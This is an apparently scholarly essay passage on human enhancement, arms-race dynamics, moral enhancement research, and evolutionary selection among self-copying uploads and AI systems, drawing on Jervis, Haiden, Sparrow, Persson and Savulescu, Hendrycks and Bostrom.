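Rivalry would be much less dangerous if states could protect themselves without alarming anyone. Jervis thinks they nearly can when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognise one another and an aggressor reveals itself by the weapons it buys. He takes defence to mean essentially keeping the enemy out of your territory, so a purely defensive weapon can do this but cannot enter the enemy's territory, and a fortress is the clearest example.

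A soldier, unlike a fortress, can cross a border, so an enhancement that protects him, such as faster-clotting blood, can help invaders as well as defenders. Immunity to a biological weapon would protect a civilian population, but it would also protect the troops of a government that planned to release the weapon. Ordinary equipment has the same problem. Jervis points out that criminals as well as police can wear bulletproof vests, and that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops.

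Dispositions might be easier than bodies to classify as offensive or defensive, but rivals could not easily verify them. A population that could fight only to repel an invasion would have about as defensive a character as anyone could design, and its neighbours would have little to fear if they knew this. However, spy planes can photograph fortresses but not dispositions. A government could also announce that its soldiers were gentle while secretly preparing to reverse the treatment that made them so, so the announcement would do very little to calm a rival that could not verify it.

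In the worst of Jervis's possible worlds, attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If the defender has the advantage, being unable to tell them apart is less serious, because states can be fairly safe without a large lead over their rivals. He thinks most of history has been like this second world. Enhancements that mainly help people survive might keep us in it. A treatment that removed soldiers' empathy, if it worked, would probably push us towards the worst world, because outsiders could not see it and would have good reason to fear it.

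### Whether states could agree to hold back

States have occasionally agreed to limit weapons that they wanted. Jervis says that treaties against offensive weapons have been rare, and cites the Washington naval agreements and the treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles as examples. He counts missile defences as offensive because a state that could shield its own cities could threaten others more freely. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002. But the missile-defence treaty had held for thirty years, through some of the worst periods of the Cold War, which is evidence against the idea that rivals never give up anything useful.

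Those treaties dealt with battleships and missile sites, which are large and difficult to hide. An enhancement laboratory may look like an ordinary hospital laboratory, or be one. The scholar William Gardner suggests that a drug developed for migraines might turn out to sharpen memory. *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies* (Michael Haiden, 2022) starts from Gardner's doubts about a ban and asks what would have to change in international politics before ethical arguments about enhancement could make any difference.

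He imagines that country A is considering making its soldiers more durable and switching off their empathy and disgust. Ethicists in A are ready to stop the plan, by force if necessary. Country B intends to attack A and is considering the same technology, but ethicists there promise to block its use. Even if B's ethicists are sincere, the authorities might catch them. If A's ethicists succeed and B's fail, A will fall to soldiers who feel no empathy for its inhabitants.

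In the Stag Hunt, such doubts compound quickly. If A's ethicists are 80 per cent sure that their counterparts in B are honest, and give honest ones a 60 per cent chance of success, the probability of restraint in B is only 48 per cent. That is already below one half, and A would need a much higher probability to justify its own restraint if defeat meant the end of the country.

Haiden considers three ways to make states trust one another and finds all of them too weak. International institutions can discourage cheating, because states that expect to need one another's help again care about their reputations. But the temptation to cheat grows with the reward. A person who would never take drugs to win a friendly bicycle race against a neighbour might do so at the Olympics. Countries that led in enhancement would have little reason to join a treaty, while those behind might join in the hope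 of catching up. Haiden accepts that the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, won almost universal support, but points out that substitutes already existed, so use of the restricted chemicals would probably have fallen anyway.

The spread of democracy would not be enough either. Democracies seldom fight one another, but they still compete for trade. Haiden recalls that the United States once regarded Japan, a democratic ally, as its main economic rival. Voters who would never support a war against a friendly democracy might still remove a government that let its workers fall behind.

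His third candidate is shared norms. Votes for women spread from country to country as a norm, but no state lost power by granting them. The taboo against nuclear weapons is a better test. American officials considered breaking it in the Korean War, and when Russia recently lowered its threshold for using the weapons, the United States relaxed its own position. Haiden takes this as evidence that rivalry can weaken norms. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Haiden attributes this mostly to the certainty of retaliation, and he sees no equivalent for enhancement, since nobody treats investment in a cleverer workforce as an act of war.

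Haiden is probably right about clever workers. Soldiers without empathy are different, because neighbours might well regard them as a threat and respond with sanctions or an alliance. Haiden doubts that sanctions would do much to stop a rich and technically advanced country. But he overlooks an advantage of there being no nuclear-style retaliation. If a state can survive falling behind for a few years, it can show restraint first and see whether others follow. This works best for treatments that a government could adopt quickly once a rival had cheated, and badly for changes to embryos, where a country that started late would stay a generation behind.

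Haiden concludes that only a world state could regulate enhancement effectively. He wants it to grow slowly out of solidarity between people in different countries, and he rejects imposing it by force. He concedes that if it became a tyranny, there would be no other country to flee to and none to defeat it. A world state would also be hard to establish, because a government asked to hand over its laboratories and weapons would worry that they might be used against it. Finland had much the same worry in 1939, when the Soviet Union wanted some Finnish islands and could not convincingly promise never to use them against Finland, so Finland refused and the two went to war. And if people everywhere already felt enough solidarity to trust a world authority, weaker institutions might be sufficient.

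### The forecasts and what armies are doing now

McIntosh's paper ends with a timetable for military uses of the new technologies. The dates are median estimates from participants and authors in three conferences of the National Science Foundation, the American agency that funds basic research. Four of the dates have now passed.

The conferences' forecasts were more accurate about machines than about people. They expected uncrewed combat vehicles by 2020, and armies had them by then, although armed drones were already flying when McIntosh published the list. They also expected effective measures against nuclear attack by 2020, but no country is safe from one today. Other predictions, such as virtual battlefields realistic enough to "revolutionize" training by 2010, are too vague to score.

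The predictions about human bodies fared badly. By 2015, changes to soldiers' biochemistry were supposed to help them go without sleep, survive injuries and perform better physically and mentally. By 2025, the human body was supposed to be more durable, more energetic, easier to repair and more resistant to stress and ageing. But in slides from October 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2025) described existing ways of altering physiology, including drugs, acclimatisation, diet, exercise and sleep, as inadequate for modern warfare. The fast methods were incomplete and risked side effects, and the safe ones were slow. Soldiers were taking stimulants long before anyone made the forecast for 2015, though stimulants arguably satisfy part of it.

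McIntosh's argument would work as well on a later timetable, so the missed dates do not refute it. They do show that military demand alone cannot produce an enhancement. His paper describes an earlier DARPA project to keep soldiers mentally capable for at least 96 extra hours without sleep, and possibly more than 168. He conceded that many of the agency's ideas never work out.

DARPA's later *Smart-RBC* programme, announced in October 2025, aims to engineer red blood cells that temporarily improve performance and survival in extreme conditions. According to *DARPA Seeking Proposals for Smart Red Blood Cells Program* (2025), a notice from AABB, an association of blood and transfusion specialists, the cells should sense chemical signals in the body, process them and release molecules that alter metabolism in response. They must respond to at least two such signals and work for as long as 120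 days, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*. The cells have no nucleus and cannot transfer genetic material to the recipient, and DARPA has ruled out clinical trials or direct human testing within the programme. In the same month, a DARPA newsletter (2025) invited proposals for robots that would find and stop internal bleeding, which is treatment rather than enhancement.

The blood research shows how easily one aim can lead to another. In March 2025, the DARPA manager quoted in *Military Researchers Are Trying to Hack Troops' Blood* (2025) stressed that an earlier red-cell project was meant to protect troops and restore their normal function, for example by releasing a drug against malaria. He distinguished this from outright enhancement and said the agency was deliberately avoiding genetic manipulation. Seven months later, DARPA was presenting engineered red cells as a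 platform that could also "enhance performance". McIntosh had warned that an army that starts down this path finds few logical places to stop.

None of these programmes has a stated aim of changing soldiers' empathy, aggression or inhibition against killing. The older American projects that McIntosh surveyed dealt with energy, body temperature, attention and sleep rather than character, and the muted inhibition was his own extrapolation. Michael Goldblatt, who led one of DARPA's research offices until 2003, spoke of soldiers without "physical, physiological, or cognitive limitations", but did not mention moral ones. However, these are the published plans of one country, and an army that wanted to remove its soldiers' inhibitions would have good reason to keep quiet about it. A worried rival could not take the lack of an announcement as proof of restraint.

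## Which traits people would choose to enhance, and whether chosen kindness would spread

If enhancement treatments went on sale, people would choose changes for themselves and their children, so governments would not make every choice. Even a competitive world might be fairly gentle if enough people chose to be kinder and did well as a result, but surveys suggest that few would choose to be kinder.

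### What people say they would change

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies that asked young, healthy people about drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants rated how fundamental each of 19 traits was to a person's identity and said whether they would be willing to enhance it. According to Carter's *Putting a Price on Empathy* (2015), only 9 per cent would enhance their kindness and 13 per cent their empathy, the lowest figures in the study. Participants rated these two traits the most fundamental. Social comfort, meaning ease with new people, scored about half as high on the identity scale, and 26 per cent would enhance it. Reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness were rated least fundamental, according to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008).

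People who were reluctant to take the drugs most often cited a concern for authenticity, and did not necessarily think the drugs were wrong. How morally acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

When the economist Robin Hanson discussed the paper on his blog, Overcoming Bias, his readers suggested less flattering explanations. They said that asking for a kindness pill means admitting a lack of kindness, which is more embarrassing than being bad at maths, and that people who already think they are kind see nothing to fix. One reader had imagined a drug that made people kinder in every encounter, even where they were already kind enough, but much preferred the idea of one that helped people sense when kindness was called for. Another study of enhancement pills gives some support to the idea that people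 see nothing to fix. According to Gizmodo's *If you could take a pill to improve your creativity*, participants who felt uncomfortable about the pills mostly said that there was no need for them.

The reluctance may also be weak. Riis and colleagues found that people no longer preferred to change less fundamental traits when advertising taglines presented a drug as enabling their fundamental selves instead of enhancing them. A company could presumably sell kindness as a way of becoming who you really are. But Carter points out that the trait in that experiment was social comfort, which people were already more willing to change.

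A general dislike of enhancement would not explain these results. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) asked each of 5,556 Americans whether they would adopt a randomly varied technology that would improve looks, health or productivity. About 53 per cent said yes. Calling the same change an enhancement rather than a restoration lowered adoption by about five percentage points, as much as a risk of severe side effects did. Among those asked about health or productivity, about 28 per cent would refuse however large the benefit.

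The comparison is rough because none of these technologies was offered as a way to make people kinder, and the two studies are 18 years apart and asked different questions. Still, the gap between 53 per cent and 9 per cent is large. If people acted as they answered, many would become more capable but few would become kinder.

The people keenest to enhance themselves might also be the most worrying candidates. Swiss researchers surveyed 326 American employees about drugs to improve mental performance, according to PsyPost's *Dark Triad personality traits linked to more favorable attitudes toward cognitive enhancement* (2021). Employees who scored higher for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) viewed the drugs more favourably, and the link was strongest for Machiavellianism. Researchers at the University of Graz found a similar pattern when they asked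 450 people about futuristic technologies, according to PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to a greater desire to enhance oneself*. These are correlations between questionnaire answers, and manipulative people may just be more open about wanting an advantage. Still, neither study supports the hope that the best people would be the first to enhance themselves.

### What parents have chosen

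Parents who choose for a child are in a different position, because the child has no established character to be untrue to. Some parents can already make a limited choice of this kind. After in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory can read the DNA of several embryos and score each one for a disease or trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then decide which embryo to transfer. Nobody edits any genes, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

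Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked Americans to imagine that they were already using IVF and could screen their embryos for free to improve a child's chance of attending a top university. About 38 per cent said they would probably do it, compared with 28 per cent for gene editing and 68 per cent for a course to prepare the child for the entrance test. People were more willing if the researchers told them that most others were doing it. Rémy Furrer and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 1,400 American adults about embryo screening and found that about three-quarters approved of it for physical diseases but only about a third for behavioral traits.

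Companies have been less hesitant, and in 2025 the American firms Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began offering embryo scores for intelligence and height as well as disease. Neither advertised a score for kindness or empathy at launch. This may be partly because geneticists can predict agreeableness, the nearest standard personality trait, far less accurately than height. But the selection of traits also fits what people told Riis and colleagues they would be willing to change.

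Embryo selection has only a small effect on any one child so far. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an expected IQ about 2.5 points above the average of the ten, although firms now claim larger gains. Patrick Turley and colleagues warned in 2021 that some variants associated with longer education are also associated with bipolar disorder, so parents who selected for longer education would slightly raise their child's risk of the disorder.

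Sex selection is evidence of how parents choose traits in practice. About 105 boys are normally born for every 100 girls. In South Korea, where sons carried on the family line and supported their parents in old age, the figure reached about 116 in 1990, after ultrasound made it easy to learn a fetus's sex and abort girls. Families' individual choices together produced a generation in which many men would struggle to find wives. The ratio returned to normal by the late 2000s, as daughters gained education and income and the preference for sons faded.

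The Korean case shows that parents will use such a technology to fit a child to the society they expect it to live in, and that their preferences can change within a generation. Whether they chose kindness would probably depend on the same expectations. Most parents would like their child to be kind, but much of the benefit of kindness goes to other people, whereas a good memory mostly benefits the child. Parents who feared that classmates would exploit a gentle child might well choose a better memory instead.

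### Each generation overtaken by the next

Parents who chose to enhance their children's abilities might find that the advantage soon disappeared. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) compares enhancements to phones and cameras, which are out of date a few years after purchase. If enhancements improved that quickly, each cohort would be ahead for a short time, then behind people only slightly younger for the rest of its life. Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race".

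His argument depends on enhancements that people cannot replace. A person can switch to a better drug or buy a new exoskeleton, but embryo selection or editing happens only once. Brain implants may also work best in small children, because the young brain has to learn to use them, as deaf children's brains learn to use cochlear implants. Publicly funding the same enhancement for everyone would not solve the problem, because that enhancement would also become obsolete. The state would have to re-enhance the whole population every few years, if that were possible.

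Sparrow estimates that people now spend 20 or 30 years near the peak of their powers relative to others. In the enhancement race he describes, this might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. They would have to work intensely then to prepare for the decades when employers preferred someone newer. They would regret not having been born slightly later, envy those who were, and feel ashamed of abilities that had once impressed everyone. Longer lives would make this worse by prolonging their obsolescence. Even people who wanted a better memory for its own sake would suffer, because others would still compare them with the next cohort.

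Any individual would have reason to accept the best enhancement available, although everyone might prefer that none were on sale. Sparrow therefore thinks a society could reasonably ban enhancements that cannot be updated. He is mainly concerned with people's welfare, but such competition would surely affect their character too. People brought up to fear younger rivals would not place much value on gentleness, and parents with a single chance to enhance an embryo would be under pressure to choose whatever traits employers rewarded.

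Sparrow accepts that the race would not happen if progress were slow, since people might tolerate decline over three or four decades as they tolerate ageing now. Gains of a few IQ points per child are far too slow to cause it. He also considers whether the later cohorts' greater wealth might benefit the earlier ones, but replies that rich societies have remained competitive, and that once people have the basics they care at least as much about their relative position as about absolute wealth.

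Research on attitudes supports only part of his picture. PsyPost reports that the 326 American employees' openness to cognitive drugs was unrelated to how competitive they or their workplaces were. Their peers' behavior may matter more. According to the philosopher Walter Veit, experiments by Dinh and colleagues found that people accepted cognitive enhancement more when more of their peers used it, but also when the environment was less competitive. *Impact of contextual factors and substance characteristics on perspectives toward cognitive enhancement*, a survey of students at four German universities, found little willingness to use such drugs overall, but signs of a contagion effect. People who dislike competing could therefore still start a race by imitating each other.

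Sparrow is more hopeful than McIntosh about regulation. Governments decide which research to fund, and they license the doctors who would install implants or alter embryos. This reasoning works well for treatments that need a clinic but less well for pills, which people can smuggle.

### The case for moral enhancement

*Moral Enhancement* (Thomas Douglas, 2008) argues that at least some enhancement would be permissible. Douglas gives the example of someone who voluntarily weakens his own racial aversion or violent impulses. The common objection that an enhanced person gains at other people's expense fails here, because other people would gain from the change. Douglas did not claim that anyone had a duty to make it.

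Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu went further in the same year, in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. They argued that human morality evolved in small groups and copes badly with problems that involve millions of strangers. Science gives individuals ever more destructive power, they argued, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up. Since it is easier to do great harm than great good, a few malicious people could outweigh everyone else's benevolence. They concluded that humanity urgently needed moral enhancement too. They thought that safe methods, if developed, should be obligatory, because "those who should take them are least likely to be inclined to use them".

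Moral enhancement would have to be very effective to protect against malicious individuals. Suppose one person in a million would cause a catastrophe if able to. A world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 such people, and a treatment that reformed 99 per cent of them would leave 80. Moral enhancement looks more useful against climate change, where it would help if most people cared somewhat more about strangers, even if a few did not.

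Vojin Rakic, whose proposal Carter discusses, doubts that compulsion is justified when it could never eliminate the risk. He would instead offer volunteers tax reductions, school allowances and better pensions. Carter expects this to backfire. People who regard empathy as part of who they are may think it priceless and be outraged by an offer of money to change it. A generous payment may also make them wonder what is wrong with the drug.

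### Freedom and the power to improve people

John Harris, who supports many other enhancements, objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong. If a drug made cruelty impossible, a person who took it would deserve no credit for refraining from cruelty. Harris preferred education and better reasoning, partly because prejudice often rests on false beliefs that people can examine and reject.

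Persson and Savulescu replied that people who already find cruelty unthinkable are no less free than others, and that someone given the same feelings by a drug would act for the same reasons as those people. This seems right for a drug that increases sympathy without affecting judgment. It is less convincing for their thought experiment, the "God Machine", which monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit a grave crime. They admit that the machine would take away some freedom but argue that preventing murder might be worth that loss.

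In *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2014), Sparrow raises a different worry about freedom. A teacher who wants to change a pupil's values has to give reasons, and the pupil can argue back. Whoever decides that a person should take a drug can change that person's values without giving reasons, and so has power over them. Defenders can answer that much moral education works by habit and example, and that an adult who chooses the drug is under nobody's power. This answer works for Douglas's volunteer but not for an obligatory programme, whose designers would be unenhanced humans with their own interests.

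The public seems to share some of this unease. *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement* (Specker, Schermer and Reiner, 2017) asked 293 Americans to imagine a 13-year-old bully in a programme to increase empathy. Those who read that the programme used a daily pill were significantly more troubled than those who read that it used a video game.

In his paper on obsolescence, Sparrow also argues that moral enhancement would end the rat race only if nearly everyone had it, and that people who expected to lose out to unenhanced rivals would have reason to refuse it. He adds that the enhanced might exclude others for decent reasons. Adults who want a proper game of bridge can't include a small child, and people capable of very demanding forms of cooperation might likewise be unable to include those who were less trustworthy.

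### What drugs have done so far

Much of the early optimism about moral enhancement came from research on oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that an oxytocin nasal spray made people more willing to trust a stranger with money. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with many more participants and found no overall effect. *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement* (Sandberg and Fabiano, 2017) cites several oxytocin studies as signs that moral enhancement may be feasible, but the study it cites for empathy found that the hormone increased envy and gloating.

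Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2015 that a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram made healthy people pay more to prevent electric shocks, both to themselves and to a stranger. The drug changed a moral choice, though only briefly and in a laboratory. Greater reluctance to cause harm could also be a fault in someone who has to restrain an attacker.

The best evidence about conduct outside the laboratory comes from drug treatment. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed more than 25,000 Swedes with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and found that men's crime rate was about a third lower while they were taking medication. The drugs may have improved the men's impulse control without changing what they cared about. Training has not done much better than drugs. Ute Kreplin and colleagues (2018) reviewed experiments on meditation and found that the gains in compassion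 depended on weak study designs.

No intervention has yet been shown to make healthy people behave reliably better over years. Persson and Savulescu themselves conceded in 2012 that moral enhancement "worthy of the name is practically impossible at present".

### A simulation of people choosing their motives

Sandberg and Fabiano built a computer model of what might happen if the drugs did work and people could choose how much to care about one another. Each of its 100 agents has a social value orientation, which sets how much weight it gives to its own benefit and to the other player's. The table shows how agents with five different orientations would judge an invented outcome that gives the agent 6 and the other player 2. The last three rows extend the weights that Sandberg and Fabiano give for the first two.

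| Orientation | Weight on own benefit | Weight on partner's benefit | Satisfaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Altruist | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prosocial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Individualist | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Competitor | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Sadomasochist | −0.5 | −0.5 | −4 |

An agent can mix orientations. *w* lists the strength of each orientation, α the weight each one places on the agent's own benefit, and β the weight each one places on the partner's. An outcome of *S* for the agent and *O* for the partner then gives the agent a satisfaction of *S*(*w*·α) + *O*(*w*·β). The model also records vitality, the total benefit the agent receives. An altruist who gives everything away can be very satisfied but have almost no vitality.

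The simulation runs for 5,000 rounds. In each round, every agent plays ten games with randomly chosen partners. Each player has two options, and in the standard version the computer draws the benefits at random. Agents know one another's preferences and choose equilibrium strategies, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

After the games, an agent compares itself with others and moves its orientation towards that of a more successful agent. The rule is *w*(new) = (1 − *r*)*w*(old) + *r* × *w*(other), so with an imitation rate *r* of 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way. It can judge success by the other agent's satisfaction or by how much it would itself have liked the other's results. There is also a 1 per cent chance that part of its orientation changes at random.

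With nothing else in the model, the population settled into being either nearly all prosocial or nearly all sadomasochistic, with agents wanting both players to do badly. Both states are stable because the agents agree about what they want and can all get it. Competitors can't all be satisfied, since each wants to do well while its partner does badly.

Sandberg and Fabiano then removed agents whose vitality fell below a threshold, usually set at the bottom 5 per cent, and replaced each with a typical human. This almost always made the sadomasochistic state unstable and left only the prosocial one. The results were very similar when they used copies of random agents instead, though orientations became more varied. This suggests that the effect did not depend on typical humans already being fairly prosocial.

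With a threshold near 1 per cent, the population became a shifting mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents. Most other changes, including changes to how agents judged success and whom they copied, made little difference, although celebrities with unusual values could temporarily spread those values to much of the population. High imitation rates produced uniform populations, which cooperated well but had few members able to resist an invasion by non-cooperators.

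The Prisoner's Dilemma produced less stable behavior. In the earlier example of two armies, mutual restraint gave each side 4 and mutual ruthlessness gave each 2, while a lone ruthless side got 5 and its victim 1. A prosocial agent judges each outcome by the average of the two payoffs. If its partner cooperates, that average is 4 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If its partner defects, the averages are 3 and 2, so it cooperates either way. Two prosocial agents therefore get 4 each, but an individualist can defect against a prosocial agent and get 5. In the simulation, populations switched between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting, and agents used to defection were sometimes less satisfied after a switch to cooperation, even though they received more.

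Sandberg and Fabiano also considered a single agent who thinks ahead before changing its orientation. They found that an individualist among typical humans would do better, by its own selfish standard, if it became more prosocial. An altruist would do better by its own standard if it cared more about itself, while a prosocial agent had no reason to change. They report that the result for individualists also holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the payoffs above it would not, because a prosocial partner cooperates anyway and an individualist gains more by exploiting it. Selfish agents gain from becoming kinder in that game only if their partners notice and respond. Real people can fake kindness, which would weaken the incentive to become kinder. Memory and reputation, which the model leaves out, might restore some of it.

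The reassuring result also depends on how harshly a society treats failure. Sandberg and Fabiano think a realistic threshold is below 5 per cent and quite possibly below 1 per cent, since few people in rich countries die of poverty. At that level the model has no single stable outcome, unless the only changes on sale are prosocial and individualistic ones. Regulating which changes are sold might therefore matter more than trying to make everybody take the same drug. The sadomasochistic state is implausible as a forecast, because hardly anyone would buy a drug to enjoy their own ruin. It also became unstable when agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma.

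Even in the good outcome, the prosocial state, people would be about as kind as we are, because that state is close to the ordinary human mixture of concern for oneself and others. The model also leaves out conflict between groups. Its agents can revise their motives after every ten games, whereas a child whose parents chose its disposition at the embryo stage might have to live with that choice permanently.

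## Values shaped by selection when no one chooses them

A population's character can change without anyone deciding that it should. This differs from parents selecting an embryo or a government removing its soldiers' inhibitions, which are decisions even when the government acts out of fear of its rivals. Imagine a community of uploads in which some love long holidays and others would rather work. The workers earn more and spend the money on running extra copies of themselves, which also prefer work. After enough rounds of copying, hardly anyone takes a holiday, although no upload has changed its mind.

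### Selection without genes

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Dan Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that these conditions do not require genes or even reproduction, because imitation can also make later versions resemble earlier ones. In his example, Google's Chrome browser drew users away from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

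Uploads that could copy themselves would meet all three conditions, so selection could give the urge to expand a new function even if it lost its old one, as Ćirković thought it would.

A variant with a small advantage can take over a population if the advantage lasts. If it leaves 10 per cent more copies per generation than its rivals and starts as one individual in a thousand, it makes up half the population after 73 generations and 99 per cent after 121. Reaching half would take about 1,800 years with human generations of 25 years, but only about ten weeks for minds that copied themselves once a day.

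Digital minds may copy or modify themselves more than once a day. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, notes that a copy of an upload would need no childhood, so a population of uploads could double in days or less. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. These modifications would also supply the new variants that selection needs.

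Editing can work against selection too. The Price equation, a general description of how a trait's average changes, has one term for each:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* measures the trait, *w* is the number of successors an individual leaves, and Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an individual and its successors. A bar marks an average. The first term measures the effect of selection, and the second measures the effect of changes in the trait as it is passed on.

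Suppose half of a population is gentle (*z* = 1) and half is ruthless (*z* = 0), and that each gentle mind leaves one successor while each ruthless mind leaves two. The first term is −0.25/1.5, or −1/6, so the gentle share falls from a half to a third. If someone edited a quarter of the new ruthless minds to make them gentle, the second term would be +1/6 and the gentle share would stay at a half. Selection can therefore be counteracted, but someone would have to make this correction in every generation and have the power to impose it.

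### Bostrom's two scenarios

Evolution has produced consciousness, language and reason, but Bostrom argues that this record is weak evidence that it will go on producing good things. His paper opposes the contrary view, which he calls Panglossian. Even if life on 99.9 per cent of planets died out before intelligent beings evolved, those on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success. And even if progress was almost inevitable until now, the trend could still reverse. He describes two futures in which life becomes ever more complex and intelligent while everything we care about disappears.

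In the first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads learn to divide minds into modules and trade them. An upload stops doing arithmetic because it can buy the service from a specialist. Then it hires a language module, and finally an executive module that scans its goals and runs its affairs. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually, minds with a human structure may have no niche left.

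If the remaining systems are not conscious, this society could be enormously rich but have nobody to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters just as much as a biological one, so he does not object to machines replacing biological humans. He also concedes that the most efficient arrangement might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind, because the modules may work well only when they fit one another. The scenario depends on whether consciousness helps a mind compete, which nobody knows.

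The second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", could occur even if minds remained conscious. Humour, love, games and friendship helped our ancestors reproduce, but they might not help future minds do so. Selection could instead favour workers who do nothing but dull, repetitive tasks to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom explains this as a temporary mismatch between evolved desires and modern conditions. Evolution gave us desires for sex and child-rearing but no great desire for reproduction itself, so few men donate to sperm banks constantly, as a man who wanted as many children as possible would. If technology and society stood still, selection would probably remove the mismatch. He cites the Hutterites, a religious group who reject birth control and whose women had nine children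 on average.

Our prosperity may be temporary, because it depends on economies growing faster than populations. A single upload whose copies doubled daily would have more than eight billion copies after 33 days, and no economy could keep up. Even if uploads spread through space at the speed of light, their population could soon outgrow the resources within reach. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until most minds could barely pay for their existence.

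Art and play might survive as ways to advertise ability. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and a good joke may show intelligence that is hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much of either. Uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly using fewer resources than a display would take. Some displays are also worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

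He calls minds that keep worthwhile interests "eudaemonic agents", after the Greek word for flourishing, and contrasts them with agents who only maximise fitness. The fitness-maximisers could win by taking the eudaemonic agents' resources until none of them survived, or just by growing faster. Suppose eudaemonic agents start with 99 per cent of all wealth and grow 1 per cent richer each year, while the maximisers grow 2 per cent richer. After 1,000 years, the eudaemonic agents would be about 21,000 times richer than at the start but would own only about half of one per cent of the total.

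Bostrom considers even this a disaster, because the maximisers would have used up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. Someone who thinks mainly about the people who exist might disagree and call the eudaemonic agents' situation splendid, since they have lost nothing they owned. Their situation would be much worse if the maximisers then used their 99.5 per cent to take the rest.

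### Why a singleton might be the only remedy

If the default future looks like either scenario, Bostrom sees two possible responses. One is to prevent fitness-maximisers from arising. Error-correcting codes could eliminate random copying mistakes, but minds would still change as they learned, grew and exchanged modules. Preventing all such change would require a static society. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure to do so.

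The other response is to change which kinds of minds succeed. A society could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that kept their worthwhile interests, so that they always had somewhere to thrive. It would not have to eliminate the other kinds. Property-owning robots without feelings might produce so much that the subsidised minds ended up with more resources in total, even if their share was smaller.

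Bostrom gives three reasons why relying on people who value such lives to pay for them may fail. Powerful maximisers might steal from the others or lobby for laws that favour themselves. The eudaemonic agents' values might drift, or their offspring might not share them. And everyone who wants worthwhile lives to exist in the far future has a reason to let somebody else pay, since one person's contribution makes almost no difference.

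A single country could adopt the taxes and subsidies, but selection would then act among countries, and those that spent everything on growth would outperform those that protected play and friendship. A protective country that expected this might drop its policy well before any other country overtook it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of states, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that included a means of enforcement.

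His conclusion is conditional, since he sees no strong reason to think the default future is or isn't dystopian, and he warns that a singleton could become a permanent tyranny. He also describes how eudaemonic agents might survive without a singleton at first. They could join the winning coalition in a war over resources, and remain safe afterwards if minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance. But he thinks such an alliance would then be a singleton, reached by a wasteful and dangerous route.

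### Farming and the evolutionary future

Both of Bostrom's scenarios are imaginary, but Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* proposes a historical case, the rise of agriculture. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did and could support larger populations. When the two fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming, until farmers made up nearly all of the world's population.

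Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, and the writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. Many families must have chosen to plant a field, but Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents, so no one could have chosen between a world of farmers and a world of foragers.

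He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The result need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied, because the parties chose them. It also excludes competition that someone has set up for a purpose, such as an election or a regulated market.

Agriculture fits the definition, but it also shows why such a future can be hard to judge. Farming eventually made cities, writing and modern medicine possible, and most people now would not want to undo it. It also left the first farmers' descendants in poor health for thousands of years. Someone alive today might be glad that foragers had no say in the change, even though a forager who foresaw all this might reasonably have refused it.

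Assadi describes two ways competition could shape the far future. If technology stopped advancing, whatever practices were most competitive at that point might remain dominant indefinitely. Alternatively, competition might change what people want. Even if they later managed to stop competing and choose their future together, they would choose according to values shaped by competition.

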